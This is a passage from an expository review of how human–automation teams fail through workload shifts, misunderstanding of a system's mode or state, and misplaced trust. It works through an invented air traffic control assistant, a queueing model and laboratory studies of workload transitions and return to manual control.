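# Workload, misunderstanding and misplaced trust as failure modes in human–automation teams

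## What a human–automation team is and the three ways it fails

In a human–automation team, people and automated systems work together on a task. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have examined these teams for decades in cockpits and control rooms, and more recently wherever AI systems give advice or act on a person's behalf. Much of their work concerns how these teams fail, which can happen even when the machine has no fault and the person is good at the job. The person's workload may jump too quickly, or they may misunderstand what the system is doing, or trust it more or less than it deserves.

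### Teams and tools

A human–automation team consists of one or more people and an automated system, which may be an AI, that share a task and depend on each other's actions. The operator is the person who supervises, directs or works alongside the system. Mutual dependence distinguishes a team from a person using a tool. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a research review written mainly with military operations in mind, gives the example of an infantry soldier who relies heavily on a gun, a helmet and a map. The soldier does better with them, but none of them has a role of its own to coordinate. The review also excludes subordinates who each report to an officer and receive separate orders.

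In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) borrow four forms of dependence between team members from the psychology of human teams. In pooled work, each member adds to the result without dealing with the others. In sequential work, one member must act before another can. In reciprocal work, two members go back and forth, and in intensive work, everyone interacts at once. Hughes and Habli applied this and other team characteristics to 53 experimental papers and found five quite different types of human-AI team. In one paper, a person and a face-recognition system controlled entry to a building; in another, two people and an AI system carried out aerial reconnaissance photography. Hughes and Habli question whether findings transfer between such teams, so a result about pilots, for example, may not hold for doctors.

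Researchers also disagree about what separates a tool from a teammate. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, base the distinction largely on predictability. An autopilot is a tool because the pilot sets its heading and altitude and can easily check the result. But a pilot who flies a dangerous mission with a drone as wingman has to rely on its help in situations that nobody specified beforehand, so the drone counts as a teammate. This distinction is awkward for studying failure, because a pilot and an autopilot also depend on each other's actions, and those actions can also become badly uncoordinated. The broad definition covers both the autopilot and the drone. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman would drop the team metaphor because it may lead users to expect more than designers can deliver. The National Academies committee kept it but denied that it makes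 the person and the machine equals.

According to *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), interdependence requires that people can follow the machine's actions, anticipate its next step, and steer it. The National Academies committee expected a human–AI team to do better than either party alone only if people can understand and predict the system, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions from its output, and control it in time. Overload, misunderstanding, and misplaced trust each break at least one of these conditions.

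### How much the system does

Degree of automation means how much of a task the system does, from gathering information to acting, and with how little human approval. The usual way of breaking it down comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, who split a task into four stages. Take an air traffic controller with an AI assistant that helps to put arriving aircraft in order:

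1. Gathering information: the assistant collects radar positions, flight plans and wind readings and puts them on one screen.
2. Analysing it: the assistant estimates when each aircraft will reach the runway and marks pairs that will arrive too close together.
3. Recommending: the assistant proposes a landing sequence.
4. Acting: the assistant sends each aircraft the speed and heading that the sequence requires.

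Designers can automate each stage to a different extent. An assistant that proposes a sequence and waits for the controller to approve it has a lower degree of automation than one that sends its instructions unless the controller objects within ten seconds.

Parasuraman and colleagues warned that automation changes people's work as well as reducing it. The controller who used to work out sequences now checks them, which demands attention at different moments. The National Academies committee interpreted the experiments as showing that systems carrying out an entire function, from data to action, leave people furthest "out of the loop", meaning poorly informed about the process and badly placed to step in. Automation that helps people understand a situation carries the least risk of this. Some researchers reject scales of automation because the scales seem to treat people and machines as interchangeable.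 Defenders answer that the scales describe the many ways of sharing a task, and that the share can change during the task.

### Workload, awareness, models and trust

Workload is the demand a task places on a person relative to that person's capacity at the time. Handling the same ten aircraft is a heavier workload at the end of a night shift than at the start. A workload transition is a change between low and high demand, especially a sudden one.

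Situation awareness means perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. These three parts come from the engineer Mica Endsley's 1988 definition, which the National Academies committee uses. An air traffic controller may see that two aircraft are converging (perception) and realise that the one behind is faster (understanding), but fail to work out that they will be too close in two minutes (anticipation).

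A mental model is the operator's working idea of how the system behaves and where it fails. William Rouse and Nancy Morris, quoted by the National Academies committee, say that it lets a person describe what a system is for, explain what it is doing and predict what it will do. A mental model lasts from one shift to the next, whereas situation awareness has to be updated minute by minute. A controller can therefore lose track of the traffic despite knowing the assistant well, or follow the traffic closely and still misunderstand why the assistant is doing what it does.

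John Lee and Katrina See defined trust in 2004 as the attitude that a system will help one reach a goal under uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is what the operator does, such as accepting, checking, overriding or ignoring the system. Reliance does not always match trust. In Lee and See's framework, as the National Academies committee summarises it, trust and self-confidence shape what a person intends to do, while workload and the demands of the task help to determine what the person does. A controller who distrusts the assistant may accept its sequence anyway because she has no time to make her own. Relying on a system that is worse at the task than the operator can even be sensible if it frees the operator for something more important. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is in the case at hand.

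### One controller, three failures

The landing assistant is invented, but it is modelled on a similar imaginary system that Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) analysed in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*. They drew on a real incident in December 2023. An aircraft had declared a fuel emergency, and a controller facing a "complex and high workload scenario" missed an opportunity to land it earlier.

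Suppose that a controller has twelve aircraft inbound and has spent the past hour approving the assistant's sequences. The wind moves outside the range the assistant was designed for, so it withdraws its sequence, as intended, and hands the task back. The controller could normally order twelve aircraft by hand, because she would fit them in one at a time as they arrived. Now she has to construct the whole order at once while pilots keep calling. For a few minutes the sudden demand exceeds her capacity, and two aircraft get too close. This is a workload failure, specifically a failed return to manual control, in which the operator takes over a task that the automation has failed to do.

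On another day the assistant keeps working, but the sequence changes six times in ten minutes. The assistant recalculates with every new wind reading, and a difference of a few seconds is enough to swap two aircraft. The controller takes each change as a sign that the assistant has detected a conflict, so she starts turning aircraft away from each other. Every turn alters the arrival times, which produces yet another sequence. She has the eyesight and skill for the job, but her mental model of the assistant is wrong. Larwood and colleagues list a frequently changing sequence as a failure mode, along with recommendations that the operator cannot understand quickly enough or at all. A well-known form of misunderstanding is mode confusion, in which the operator acts on the belief that the system is in one mode when it is in another. If the assistant had a setting that froze the sequence, and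 the controller wrongly believed she had switched it on, she might give pilots a sequence that was about to change.

A human–automation team can also fail because the human trusts the automation too much or too little. Suppose that after months of good sequences, the controller approves one without reading it. It puts a light aircraft close behind a heavy jet, whose wake is dangerous to it. She could have caught the error, because her screen shows the weights of both aircraft. Human-factors researchers describe this kind of error as complacency, which means checking an automated system less often than its failure rate and the stakes warrant, or as automation bias, which means relying on a system's advice or lack of alerts instead of other available evidence. Trust is too low if, after two bad sequences, the controller ignores the next twenty, most of them better than her own, and aircraft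 burn fuel in holding patterns. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley gave these errors their standard names, "misuse" for overreliance and "disuse" for neglecting a system that would have helped.

### Machine faults and human slips

Some failures in the same control tower are caused by the machine or the controller alone. If a software error stores the wrong weight for the jet and the screen shows that weight, even a careful controller with plenty of time and well-calibrated trust would approve the sequence, so the fault is in the machine. If the controller reads a good sequence correctly but gives the instruction to the wrong call sign, she has made a slip that she could just as easily have made with paper and pencil.

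A rough way to tell a team failure from a machine or human failure is to imagine changing one party at a time. The fault is probably in the machine if no reasonable operator could have caught the error, and with the person if the error would have happened without automation. A team failure usually goes away if either side changes. The overloaded controller would have coped if the handover had been more gradual, or if she had spent an hour building the sequence herself.

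The test works less well for misplaced trust, because the sequence the controller approved really was bad. It counts as a team failure if occasional errors of that kind could be expected and she had the evidence to catch this one. Some cases will be borderline. *Trusted Partners*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, groups the factors that matter in human–machine teaming under the human, the machine and their interaction, and adds that all of them are intertwined.

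### How one failure sets off another

The controller who approves sequences without reading them also stops following the traffic. When the assistant then hands the task back, she doesn't know where the aircraft are, so her excess trust leads to overload. The National Academies review describes two general patterns behind this. In the "lumberjack effect", more automation improves performance while the automation works but makes people more dependent on it, so performance may suffer more when it fails. In the "multitasking effect", automation frees people to do other things, which draw their attention away from the automation.

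The three failures can also influence one another in other ways. A busy controller may accept a sequence because checking it takes time, and Parasuraman and Riley list workload among the factors that affect how well people monitor automation. A recommendation that operators cannot understand can lead to too little trust or too much. Larwood and colleagues describe how an operator may give up on the assistant or accept its output without understanding it. Remedies can cause these failures too. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, point out that explanations added to make AI advice clearer can burden users so much that they fall back on accepting the advice.

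An experiment at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory gives some reason to treat the three failures as separate, despite the links between them. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) had 24 Army aviators do four computer tasks at once while an automated controller offered relief based on a model of their workload. The researchers varied whether the display showed the automation's state and reasons, and whether the aviators chose the handover or had it forced on them. Showing the state and reasons raised workload and had no clear effect on trust, which depended most on whether the aviators had a choice over the handover. Both features affected situation awareness, and the aviators understood the situation better with the plainer display. The sample was small and the tasks were simplified, but workload, trust and situation awareness would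 probably not have responded so differently if they were all the same underlying thing.

### Where the division comes from

The division into workload, misunderstanding and misplaced trust appears to have no single author, but human-factors researchers have long studied these subjects together. Parasuraman and Riley, for example, treated trust and workload as joint influences on whether people use automation. Regulators have similar lists. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, names loss of situation awareness, complacency and the decay of manual skills as frequent problems of highly automated systems. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, warns in a design standard that automation meant to reduce workload can increase it, or cause boredom and complacency.

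Work on AI decision aids at the US Naval Postgraduate School supports two of the three classes, misunderstanding and misplaced trust. In *Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions*, Johnson, Miller and colleagues (2021) list operators who distrust the system, trust it too much, ignore it or misunderstand its recommendations, and they keep these apart from faulty output and enemy attack. They do not list workload, and in their summary of the project Johnson and colleagues leave "cognitive loading" to future research. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* also separates misunderstanding from trust. Its case study of Tesla drivers treats misjudgement of what a system can do as a significant contributor to harm, and the user's degree of trust as a separate factor.

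Ahmed and colleagues instead divide the risks into six clusters. Two of them, trust miscalibration and cognitive burden, match classes described above. The other four are unclear accountability, eroded skills, misaligned goals, and anxiety about AI, and misunderstanding has no cluster of its own. The three-way division is narrower because it covers only what goes wrong between operator and system during the task. It includes lost skill only where that makes a return to manual control harder, and it leaves out accountability for errors. Accident researchers classify automation failures in other ways, and some critics doubt that workload, situation awareness and trust explain failures.

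### Kinds of evidence

Theory and formal models predict when an operator should become overloaded, confused or too trusting. Laboratory experiments test these predictions by changing one thing at a time, such as how often an assistant errs, usually on simplified tasks where a mistake has little consequence for the participant. Simulator studies put professionals such as pilots into realistic situations, but they involve few people, who know they are in a simulator. Trials of AI advice compare the decisions that doctors and other skilled workers make with and without a system's recommendation, so they are good at detecting misplaced trust but less informative about sudden changes in workload. Accident investigations deal with real stakes and often have detailed recordings, but they start from cases that ended badly, and the investigators know the outcome. Observation of systems in everyday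 use also covers the many occasions when operators caught the error in time, but observers don't control the conditions, so causes are harder to identify.

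## How shifts in workload cause errors, in theory and in laboratory experiments

Automation usually reduces an operator's total work, but it also changes when the work arrives. The controller in the earlier example spent an easy hour approving sequences, then had to build a whole landing order at once. Psychologists have several explanations for the mistakes people make after a change like that, and they have tested some of them by suddenly speeding up or slowing down simple tasks, with surprisingly inconsistent results.

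### Why automation moves work around

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), traced the problem to how designers divide up a job. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much as possible and leave them the tasks that can't yet be automated. In a process plant or a cockpit, those tasks are usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

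An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and then has to correct her own corrections. Manual skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring automation may control the plant like a novice when she takes over. The repeated corrections add to her workload at a bad time, because people usually have to take over when something unusual has happened. Bainbridge argued that the operator then needs to be more skilled and less loaded than average, but automation tends to reduce her skill and increase her workload.

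Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display where very little happened for more than about half an hour. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Checking a computer can also take more effort than the computer saves. In a study by Ephrath that Bainbridge described, operators performed worse with a computer aid because they still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer's decisions too. Ephrath and Young found that people controlled a single process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator. Bainbridge took this to suggest that help is most useful when workload is high. By that reasoning, automation that runs a process during quiet periods and returns control to the operator in an emergency provides help at the wrong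 time.

Forty years later, Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, saw the same pattern in newer systems, with manual workload falling much of the time and mental workload often rising at critical moments. She also restated an "automation conundrum" from her earlier work: the more automated and reliable a system is, the less likely its operators are to know what they need to know and to take over successfully. She thinks AI will have this problem for as long as people have to make up for its deficiencies. She added five new ironies, most of them about how hard AI is to understand. One of them, that AI is "still not that intelligent", was about systems like the ChatGPT of 2023 and is now out of date. The conundrum doesn't depend on AI being weak, though. If Endsley is right, each takeover gets harder as systems improve, but more reliable systems also need fewer takeovers,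 so the total number of accidents could still fall.

*To automate or not to automate* describes a drastic remedy, the "cliff-edge" principle, which holds that a task should not be automated until automation can do all of it, because sharing the task between person and machine only causes problems. This would eliminate handovers only if the automation could also handle emergencies, which are often the hardest part for designers to automate.

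### Too much work and too little

The simplest theory of overload is that people have limited attention and start making errors when their tasks need more than they have. McKendrick and Harwood (2019), in *Cognitive Workload and Workload Transitions Elicit Curvilinear Hemodynamics During Spatial Working Memory*, measured one such limit. They showed thirteen students between one and ten dots for a second and, a few seconds later, asked them to click where the dots had been. The number of dots placed correctly levelled off at about five. Individual limits ranged from 3.6 to 7.5, so six dots would be manageable for one student and too many for another. Errors also began well before the limit, with students placing about three and a half dots correctly when they saw four.

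Attention may also come in several kinds. According to multiple resource theory, two similar tasks interfere with each other more than two different ones (summarised in Pontiggia, Gomez-Merino and colleagues, 2024, *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels*). A controller can probably listen to a pilot while watching the radar more easily than she can listen to two pilots at once. Pontiggia and colleagues reviewed studies that use a computer test with four tasks: keeping a moving target centred, keeping fuel tanks at the right level, watching lights and gauges, and answering radio calls.

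*Facial Movement Dynamics Reveal Workload During Complex Multitasking* (2026) reports an experiment with the same kinds of task. As the workload rose, participants got worse at tracking the target and managing the fuel. But they got slightly better at watching the gauges, at least up to a moderate load, and their radio responses became more accurate at every step, although they took longer to respond. A heavier workload therefore does not harm performance on every task equally, and an experimenter who measured only the accuracy of radio responses would have concluded that it improves performance.

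Too little work can also cause errors, and there are two main explanations. One is that an operator's attentional capacity shrinks when little is happening, so she has less attention than usual when she is suddenly needed. The other is that her capacity is intact but she is bored and her attention has drifted. After a handover, an operator whose capacity has shrunk should do everything worse for a while, whereas one whose attention has drifted should be late to notice the problem and then work normally.

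In a 110-minute experiment, *Effects of the Interaction Between Time-on-Task and Task Load on Response Lapses*, participants did either one task or two at once. Delayed responses on the single task became more common with time, and after 70 to 80 minutes they were more common than on the double task. Errors on the single task became rarer, while the double task produced more errors. Slower but no less accurate responses on the single task look more like drifting attention than shrinking attentional capacity. But the experimenters did not suddenly increase the workload at the end, so they did not properly test the shrinking-capacity account.

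### A queue of decisions

Some of the harm from a sudden increase in workload can be explained without psychology. Suppose decisions arrive at 2.7 a minute and each takes an operator 20 seconds on average. Automation handles 80% of them, so 0.54 a minute reach the operator, and she is busy 18% of the time. If the automation stops, she gets all 2.7 and is busy 90% of the time. She can still keep up, because she can finish three a minute.

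The delay changes most. In the simplest queueing model, the average time between a decision arriving and the operator finishing it is the handling time divided by the fraction of time she is free. That is 20 ÷ 0.82, or about 24 seconds, with the automation working, and 20 ÷ 0.10, or 200 seconds, without it. Her workload has gone up fivefold, but the time a decision waits before she starts on it has gone from about 4 seconds to 180.

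The delay grows so much because decisions arrive irregularly. If three arrive together while she is mostly free, she clears them before anything else happens. If she is free only a tenth of the time, the next cluster arrives before she has dealt with the last one. For the same reason, a small loss of skill can have a very large effect:

| | Decisions per minute | Time busy | Average time to finish each |
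|---|---|---|---|
| Automation working | 0.54 | 18% | 24 seconds |
| Automation stopped | 2.7 | 90% | 200 seconds |
| Automation stopped, operator takes 22 seconds instead of 20 | 2.7 | 99% | 37 minutes |

Being 10% out of practice puts an operator in a very different position. If she took more than about 22.2 seconds per decision, the queue would grow without limit.

These figures depend on decisions arriving at random and independently, and on handling times following an exponential distribution, in which most decisions are quick and a few take very long. They also depend on the operator handling decisions one at a time, in order of arrival, and never abandoning one. The averages describe a steady state, meaning a queue that has run long enough for its average length to stop changing. After the automation stops, a nearly empty queue takes about ten minutes to reach half its long-run length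 and about an hour to get close to it, so the 200-second figure overstates the delay in the first few minutes. No real shift would last long enough to reach the 37-minute long-run average in the last row, although the queue would grow towards it all day.

Other omissions make the model too optimistic. In the model, the operator works at full speed from the moment the automation stops. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants sometimes came in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Suppose our operator needs only five minutes to work out what is going on. By then 13 or 14 decisions are waiting, and the queue shrinks by only 0.3 decisions a minute once she starts, so she needs another 45 minutes on average to clear it. The model also leaves out the work of monitoring the automation, so the 18% is too low. And it gives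 every decision the same average handling time, whereas designers usually automate the easy ones first.

Real operators, however, adapt. They hurry, postpone what can wait, or accept a less careful answer. This keeps the queue short, but it can turn what would have been a delay into an error. An operator who does not hurry can also fail, because some decisions have deadlines. An instruction to keep two aircraft apart is useless if it comes 200 seconds late.

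One remedy is to have a computer take over some decisions when tasks build up. In a 1979 experiment by Chu and Rouse, which Bainbridge described, the computer took over when one other task was waiting if the operator was controlling by hand, or when three were waiting if an autopilot was in control. This helps with ordinary peaks in workload, but it can't help when the computer itself has failed.

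### What happens after a sudden change

In the queue, problems arise only when demand rises, but early experiments found that people did worse after demand fell. *Effect of Workload History on Task Performance* (Cox-Fuenzalida, 2007) describes three of these experiments, from 1973, 1980 and 1986. Each group of researchers explained the decline differently.

In 1973, Cumming and Croft gave participants a listening task that got harder and easier in cycles. They thought that people accepted more errors as the task got harder, then kept accepting them because they hadn't noticed it getting easier again. In 1980, Goldberg and Stewart tested whether wrong expectations were to blame by warning participants which way demand was changing. Characters appeared further to the right of the screen as demand rose and moved back to the left as it fell. Participants still did worse when demand was falling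 than when it was rising, and Goldberg and Stewart suggested that the fast phase had overfilled short-term memory, which then took time to clear.

In 1986, Matthews used a task that put very little strain on short-term memory. Participants looked for sums hidden among meaningless strings and judged whether the sums were true, with several seconds between displays. Performance still suffered for up to a minute after a sudden decrease in workload. Matthews proposed that people keep using the strategy they developed for the hard phase and put too much effort into a task that no longer needs it.

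Two of these three studies gave participants no training and recorded no baseline. In the third, by Matthews, training lasted 40 minutes and may have bored or tired people. Cox-Fuenzalida tried to avoid these problems in a study of 198 students. They listened to a stream of digits and pressed a key whenever they heard an odd number, an even number and another odd number in a row, such as 7-8-3. A digit came every 0.8 seconds in the hard version and every 2 seconds in the easy version, but both had ten of these sequences every three minutes. After 18 minutes of training and 18 minutes of baseline measurement, each student did nine minutes at one speed and then, without a break, nine minutes at the other.

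Students who went from hard to easy immediately did worse than their own easy baseline and were still doing worse nine minutes later. Students who went from easy to hard showed no significant loss for the first six minutes, but in the last three they too missed more targets and responded more slowly. The earlier researchers could not see this delayed loss because they had looked at only 10 to 72 seconds after the change.

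To check whether the students were just tired or bored, Cox-Fuenzalida had another 37 work at one speed for the full 18 minutes, and found no significant decline. That makes fatigue a less likely explanation, but with only 18 or 19 students at each speed, she could easily have missed a modest one.

Cox-Fuenzalida attributed the loss after a decrease in workload to recuperation, meaning that people use the easy phase to recover from the hard one, and recovering takes attention away from the task. She compared this explanation with Matthews's theory by type of error. People who are trying too hard should press the key when there is no target, while people who are recovering should miss targets. Both kinds of error increased. She still favoured recuperation, because people who are trying too hard should not miss more targets, and some of the false presses might have been correct responses that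 came too late to count. Her data could not confirm that any were late responses, so the comparison counts against Matthews's theory but does not strongly support hers.

### Experiments with the opposite result

Other experimenters found no loss in performance, or even a gain. In 1975 Krulewitz, Warm and Wohl had people watch for rare signals and found that performance improved after the pace dropped and got worse after it rose. In *Hysteresis in Mental Workload and Task Performance*, Jansen, Sawyer and colleagues (2016) combined simulated driving with a memory task and moved people from low demand to high and back. They expected hysteresis, an effect of earlier demand that continues after demand has changed, to follow the drop in demand, but found none. It did appear in how loaded people felt during the high-demand phase, though it faded towards the end.

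The most striking contrary result comes from Devlin, Moacdieh and colleagues (2020), in *Transitions Between Low and High Levels of Mental Workload can Improve Multitasking*. They asked 21 students to manage up to 16 simulated drones for 15 minutes at a time. The main task was to spot targets in the drones' video feeds. The students also had to reroute drones around a no-fly zone, fix fuel leaks and answer messages. In two of the sessions the workload stayed constant, with either 3 to 5 or 13 to 16 active feeds. In the other two it went from low to high five times, either suddenly or in steps of one to three feeds every ten seconds. Average accuracy across all the tasks was as follows:

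| | Constant workload | Gradual increases | Sudden increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| While workload was low | 85.8% | 92.7% | 95.8% |
| While workload was high | 73.0% | 82.3% | 81.6% |

Students were also generally faster, although they were slower to spot targets in the low phases of the gradual session. Devlin and colleagues concluded that changes in workload prompt people to reconsider how much effort they need, a process they call effort regulation. If the changes had instead depleted people's mental resources, students should have performed worse in the low phases than under constant low workload.

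This conclusion has two problems. Every student did the constant sessions on the first day and the changing sessions on the second, so they had more practice by the time the workload varied, which could explain some or conceivably all of the improvement. The high phases also lasted only two minutes at a time, whereas constant high workload lasted fifteen, so students may have done better simply because relief always came soon. The comparison between gradual and sudden increases is more reliable, because students did both on the second day in random order, and the differences there were small.

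The type of task probably explains part of the conflict. Students listening for digits can only change how hard they try, but students with four tasks can also move their attention between them. Moacdieh, Devlin and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Workload and Workload Transitions on Attention Allocation in a Dual-Task*, tracked the students' eyes in the same drone experiment and found that changes in workload altered how they divided their attention between the main task and the others. Having several tasks may also prevent the boredom of listening to digits for 18 minutes.

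Researchers also use different comparisons. Cox-Fuenzalida compared each student with his or her own earlier baseline, while others compare people whose workload changes with people whose workload stays constant. But performance also drifts under constant workload. A 2013 thesis, *The effects of workload transitions in a multitasking environment*, found some differences between people who went from a difficult version to an easy one and people who had the easy version throughout. Its author warned that some of these differences might come from trends in the second group rather than from the change in workload.

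The size of the change also matters, at least for how loaded people feel. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of drone swarms and asked what colour of drone had disappeared. People tended to rate their workload higher after a small decrease in swarm size than after no change, and lower after a small increase. These effects disappeared when the change was large in either direction, and Hunt and colleagues suspect that a large change gives the operator a kind of mental reset.

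Alternatively, people may simply start from their last rating and not adjust it enough unless the change is obvious. Either way, accuracy didn't follow the ratings. Small changes in the number of drones hardly affected it, but people did worse after increases of eight or more and better after decreases of that size. This is closer to Krulewitz and colleagues' result than to Cox-Fuenzalida's, although a seven-second clip can't reveal a loss that takes minutes to develop.

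There is little evidence on whether warning people of a change in workload protects their performance. Goldberg and Stewart's cue did not remove the loss after a decrease. In *Task Demand Variation in Air Traffic Control*, by Edwards, Gabets and colleagues, eight former air traffic controllers handled simulated traffic that changed gradually and as they expected. Their performance, measured by how late aircraft arrived, did not suffer. In sessions that went from heavy to light to heavy traffic, the average delay fell from about 14 seconds to slightly below zero, meaning that aircraft arrived early on average. But these controllers each had at least 22 years of experience and had completed six training runs, so we cannot attribute the result to the warning alone.

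The controllers did feel the effects of earlier workload. In sessions that went from light to heavy to light, they rated the second light period as harder work than the first (3.33 against 2.78), although the traffic was much the same. Fatigue also rose over those sessions. Edwards and colleagues suggested that a quiet period between two busy ones lets controllers recover, while one at the start lowers their alertness and makes everything afterwards feel harder. Ratings can clearly worsen for an hour or more without a matching drop in performance, perhaps because skilled people compensate with extra effort. It is unclear whether they could keep this up for a whole shift.

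### When the automation misses something

In most of these experiments the participant does the same job throughout, only faster or slower. After an automation failure, an operator also has to notice that there is a job to do. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, studied this with 204 students in a simulated air traffic control task. The students had to accept aircraft into their sector, hand them off on the way out, and keep them from coming too close to each other. Three half-hour scenarios included 30 conflicts, meaning pairs of aircraft that would come too close unless somebody acted. The automation handled 24 correctly and missed six without giving any sign of it.

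Half the students had a higher degree of automation, which resolved conflicts itself by telling one aircraft to climb. The other half had a lower degree, which highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths and left the student to work out which pairs would conflict. Every three minutes the simulation paused, and students rated their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement from 1 to 10. Griffiths and colleagues asked whether the last two ratings before each miss predicted how the student would respond to it.

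Students with the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it missed, but they resolved about as many. A slower takeover with more automation agrees with the pooled results of earlier studies. The ratings mattered as well:

- **Workload:** for each point above their own average, students were 1.75 times less likely to resolve a missed conflict.
- **Fatigue:** for each point above their own average, they were 1.40 times less likely to do so. Students who were more tired than other students also did worse, by a factor of 1.13 per point.
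- **Trust:** for each point above their own average, they were 1.36 times more likely to resolve the conflict.

These figures come from a logistic model, so they are best read as changes in odds. A student who would normally catch 70% of missed conflicts would catch about 57% when her workload was one point above her average. None of the three ratings predicted how fast students responded when both groups were analysed together, and engagement predicted neither speed nor success.

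Students missed more conflicts when their workload rose above their own average, which fits poorly with the idea that operators fail after automation errors mainly because they have had too little to do. Even with the higher degree of automation, they were 1.51 times less likely to catch a conflict for each point of increase in workload. With the lower degree, they were 2.02 times less likely to catch one and 5.76 seconds slower. The gap between 1.51 and 2.02 is weak evidence of a real difference, because allowing these relationships to vary with the degree of automation did not improve the model's predictions.

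Workload also may not have caused the misses. Griffiths and colleagues recorded workload but did not set it. If some of the six conflicts occurred in busy traffic, the traffic could have both raised the workload ratings and made those conflicts harder to see. The model allowed for differences between students but not between the six conflicts.

An earlier study by the same group, *Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails* (2022), gives a further reason for caution. It tested 102 students with the same kind of higher-degree automation and got quite different results. Workload had no effect. Rising trust made students slower to respond, unless they trusted the automation less than most people. Rising fatigue made students faster if they were less tired than average to begin with. None of these results appeared again in the comparable half of the 2025 study.

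The researchers considered several reasons for the difference. The 2025 students had done an extra hour of conflict detection beforehand, but the two groups performed about equally well, so Griffiths and colleagues doubted that this was the cause. The 2025 students also reported higher workload and more fatigue, which may have made the harm from extra workload easier to detect. Griffiths and colleagues suggested that students whose trust ratings rose in the newer study had learned to predict what the automation would do. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. They also tested four ratings against two measures of performance, both between students and within each student, so one or two of the effects in either study could be due to chance.

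Both studies also leave out the worst part of the queue example, when a person has to take over everything at once. When the automation missed a conflict, the student had one extra problem to solve while the automation kept handling most of the others. The experiments therefore test whether a busy or tired person notices a silent error, and they provide much less evidence about the effects of a sudden, large increase in work.

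Griffiths and colleagues hope that systems could eventually detect signs of strain in the operator and adjust how much they automate before she gets into trouble. Designers would first need to know which signs are reliable, and two similar studies have produced different results on this question. Each adjustment would also be a workload transition, and the laboratory results are too mixed to predict whether it would help or hinder the operator.

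## How operators misjudge a system's state, in formal models and laboratory experiments

An operator with plenty of time can still fail if she is wrong about what the system is doing. The mistake may be as small as thinking a setting is on when it is off. Engineers can search for some of these mistakes in a conventional autopilot before anyone uses it, because they can list all its settings and every way of moving between them. Nobody can write such a list for a language model, so we know how people misjudge one mainly from experiments.

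### What there is to misjudge

The controller with the imaginary landing assistant could be wrong about at least six things. The table pairs each with the part of situation awareness likely to fail first.

| What she misjudges | Example | What fails first |
|---|---|---|
| The active mode | She thinks the sequence is frozen, but it is still updating | Perception |
| Who has control | She thinks the assistant is sending speeds to pilots, but it is waiting for her approval | Perception |
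| What data the system has | She thinks it knows that a taxiway is closed, but nobody entered this | Understanding |
| What it is trying to do | She thinks it is preventing a conflict, but it is saving a few seconds | Understanding |
| How sure it is | She thinks one sequence is clearly best, but two were almost tied | Understanding |
| Whether the case is within its competence | She doesn't expect the wind to leave the range it was designed for | Anticipation |

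A controller may read the mode correctly without understanding what it implies, or understand it and still not anticipate that the assistant will change mode by itself. An early mistake also leads to later ones. If she is wrong about who has control, she will misunderstand why the aircraft aren't slowing down and expect gaps between them that won't open.

The National Academies committee has a similar list for AI systems, including the system's goals, the validity of its data, its confidence and what it will do next. It also noted that in older systems the division of work was mostly fixed, so an operator could learn it once. If tasks pass back and forth between person and AI, the current division becomes part of the operator's situation awareness, and she can lose track of it.

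### Running the machine and the mental model together

An automation surprise occurs when a system behaves differently from what its operator expects. Mode confusion is a common cause. The computer scientist John Rushby looked for surprises by describing both the system and the operator's mental model as state machines. A state machine is a list of states, a list of events, and a rule that gives the next state for each combination of current state and event. A light switch, for example, has two states, on and off, and one event, a flip.

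Suppose the system is in state *s* and the operator's mental model is in state *t*, giving a joint state (*s*, *t*). Each event, such as a button press, may change *s*, *t* or both. The analyst specifies which joint states are consistent, meaning that the operator's expectation is right. A computer then tries every event from the initial joint state, and from each new joint state it reaches, until it finds an inconsistent one or runs out of new states. The search always ends if the number of states is finite. If the computer finds an inconsistent state, it prints the events that led there. Engineers call this exhaustive search model checking and have long used it on computer hardware.

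*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) takes its example from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. In the example, the pilot dials a target altitude into the autopilot and arms "altitude capture" so that the autopilot will stop the climb there. The pilot also picks a pitch mode, which determines how the aircraft climbs, for instance at a fixed vertical speed. When the aircraft nears the target, the autopilot switches itself to a levelling-off mode and disarms altitude capture, because the new mode now does that job.

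One captain was climbing to 5,000 feet when the autopilot switched to levelling off. A tenth of a second later, he adjusted the vertical speed. This put the autopilot back into vertical speed mode, and because altitude capture was no longer armed, the autopilot would not stop the climb at 5,000 feet. As the aircraft passed that altitude, he said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." He levelled off at about 5,500 feet. He also misdiagnosed the problem, because altitude capture had armed and the autopilot had then disarmed it.

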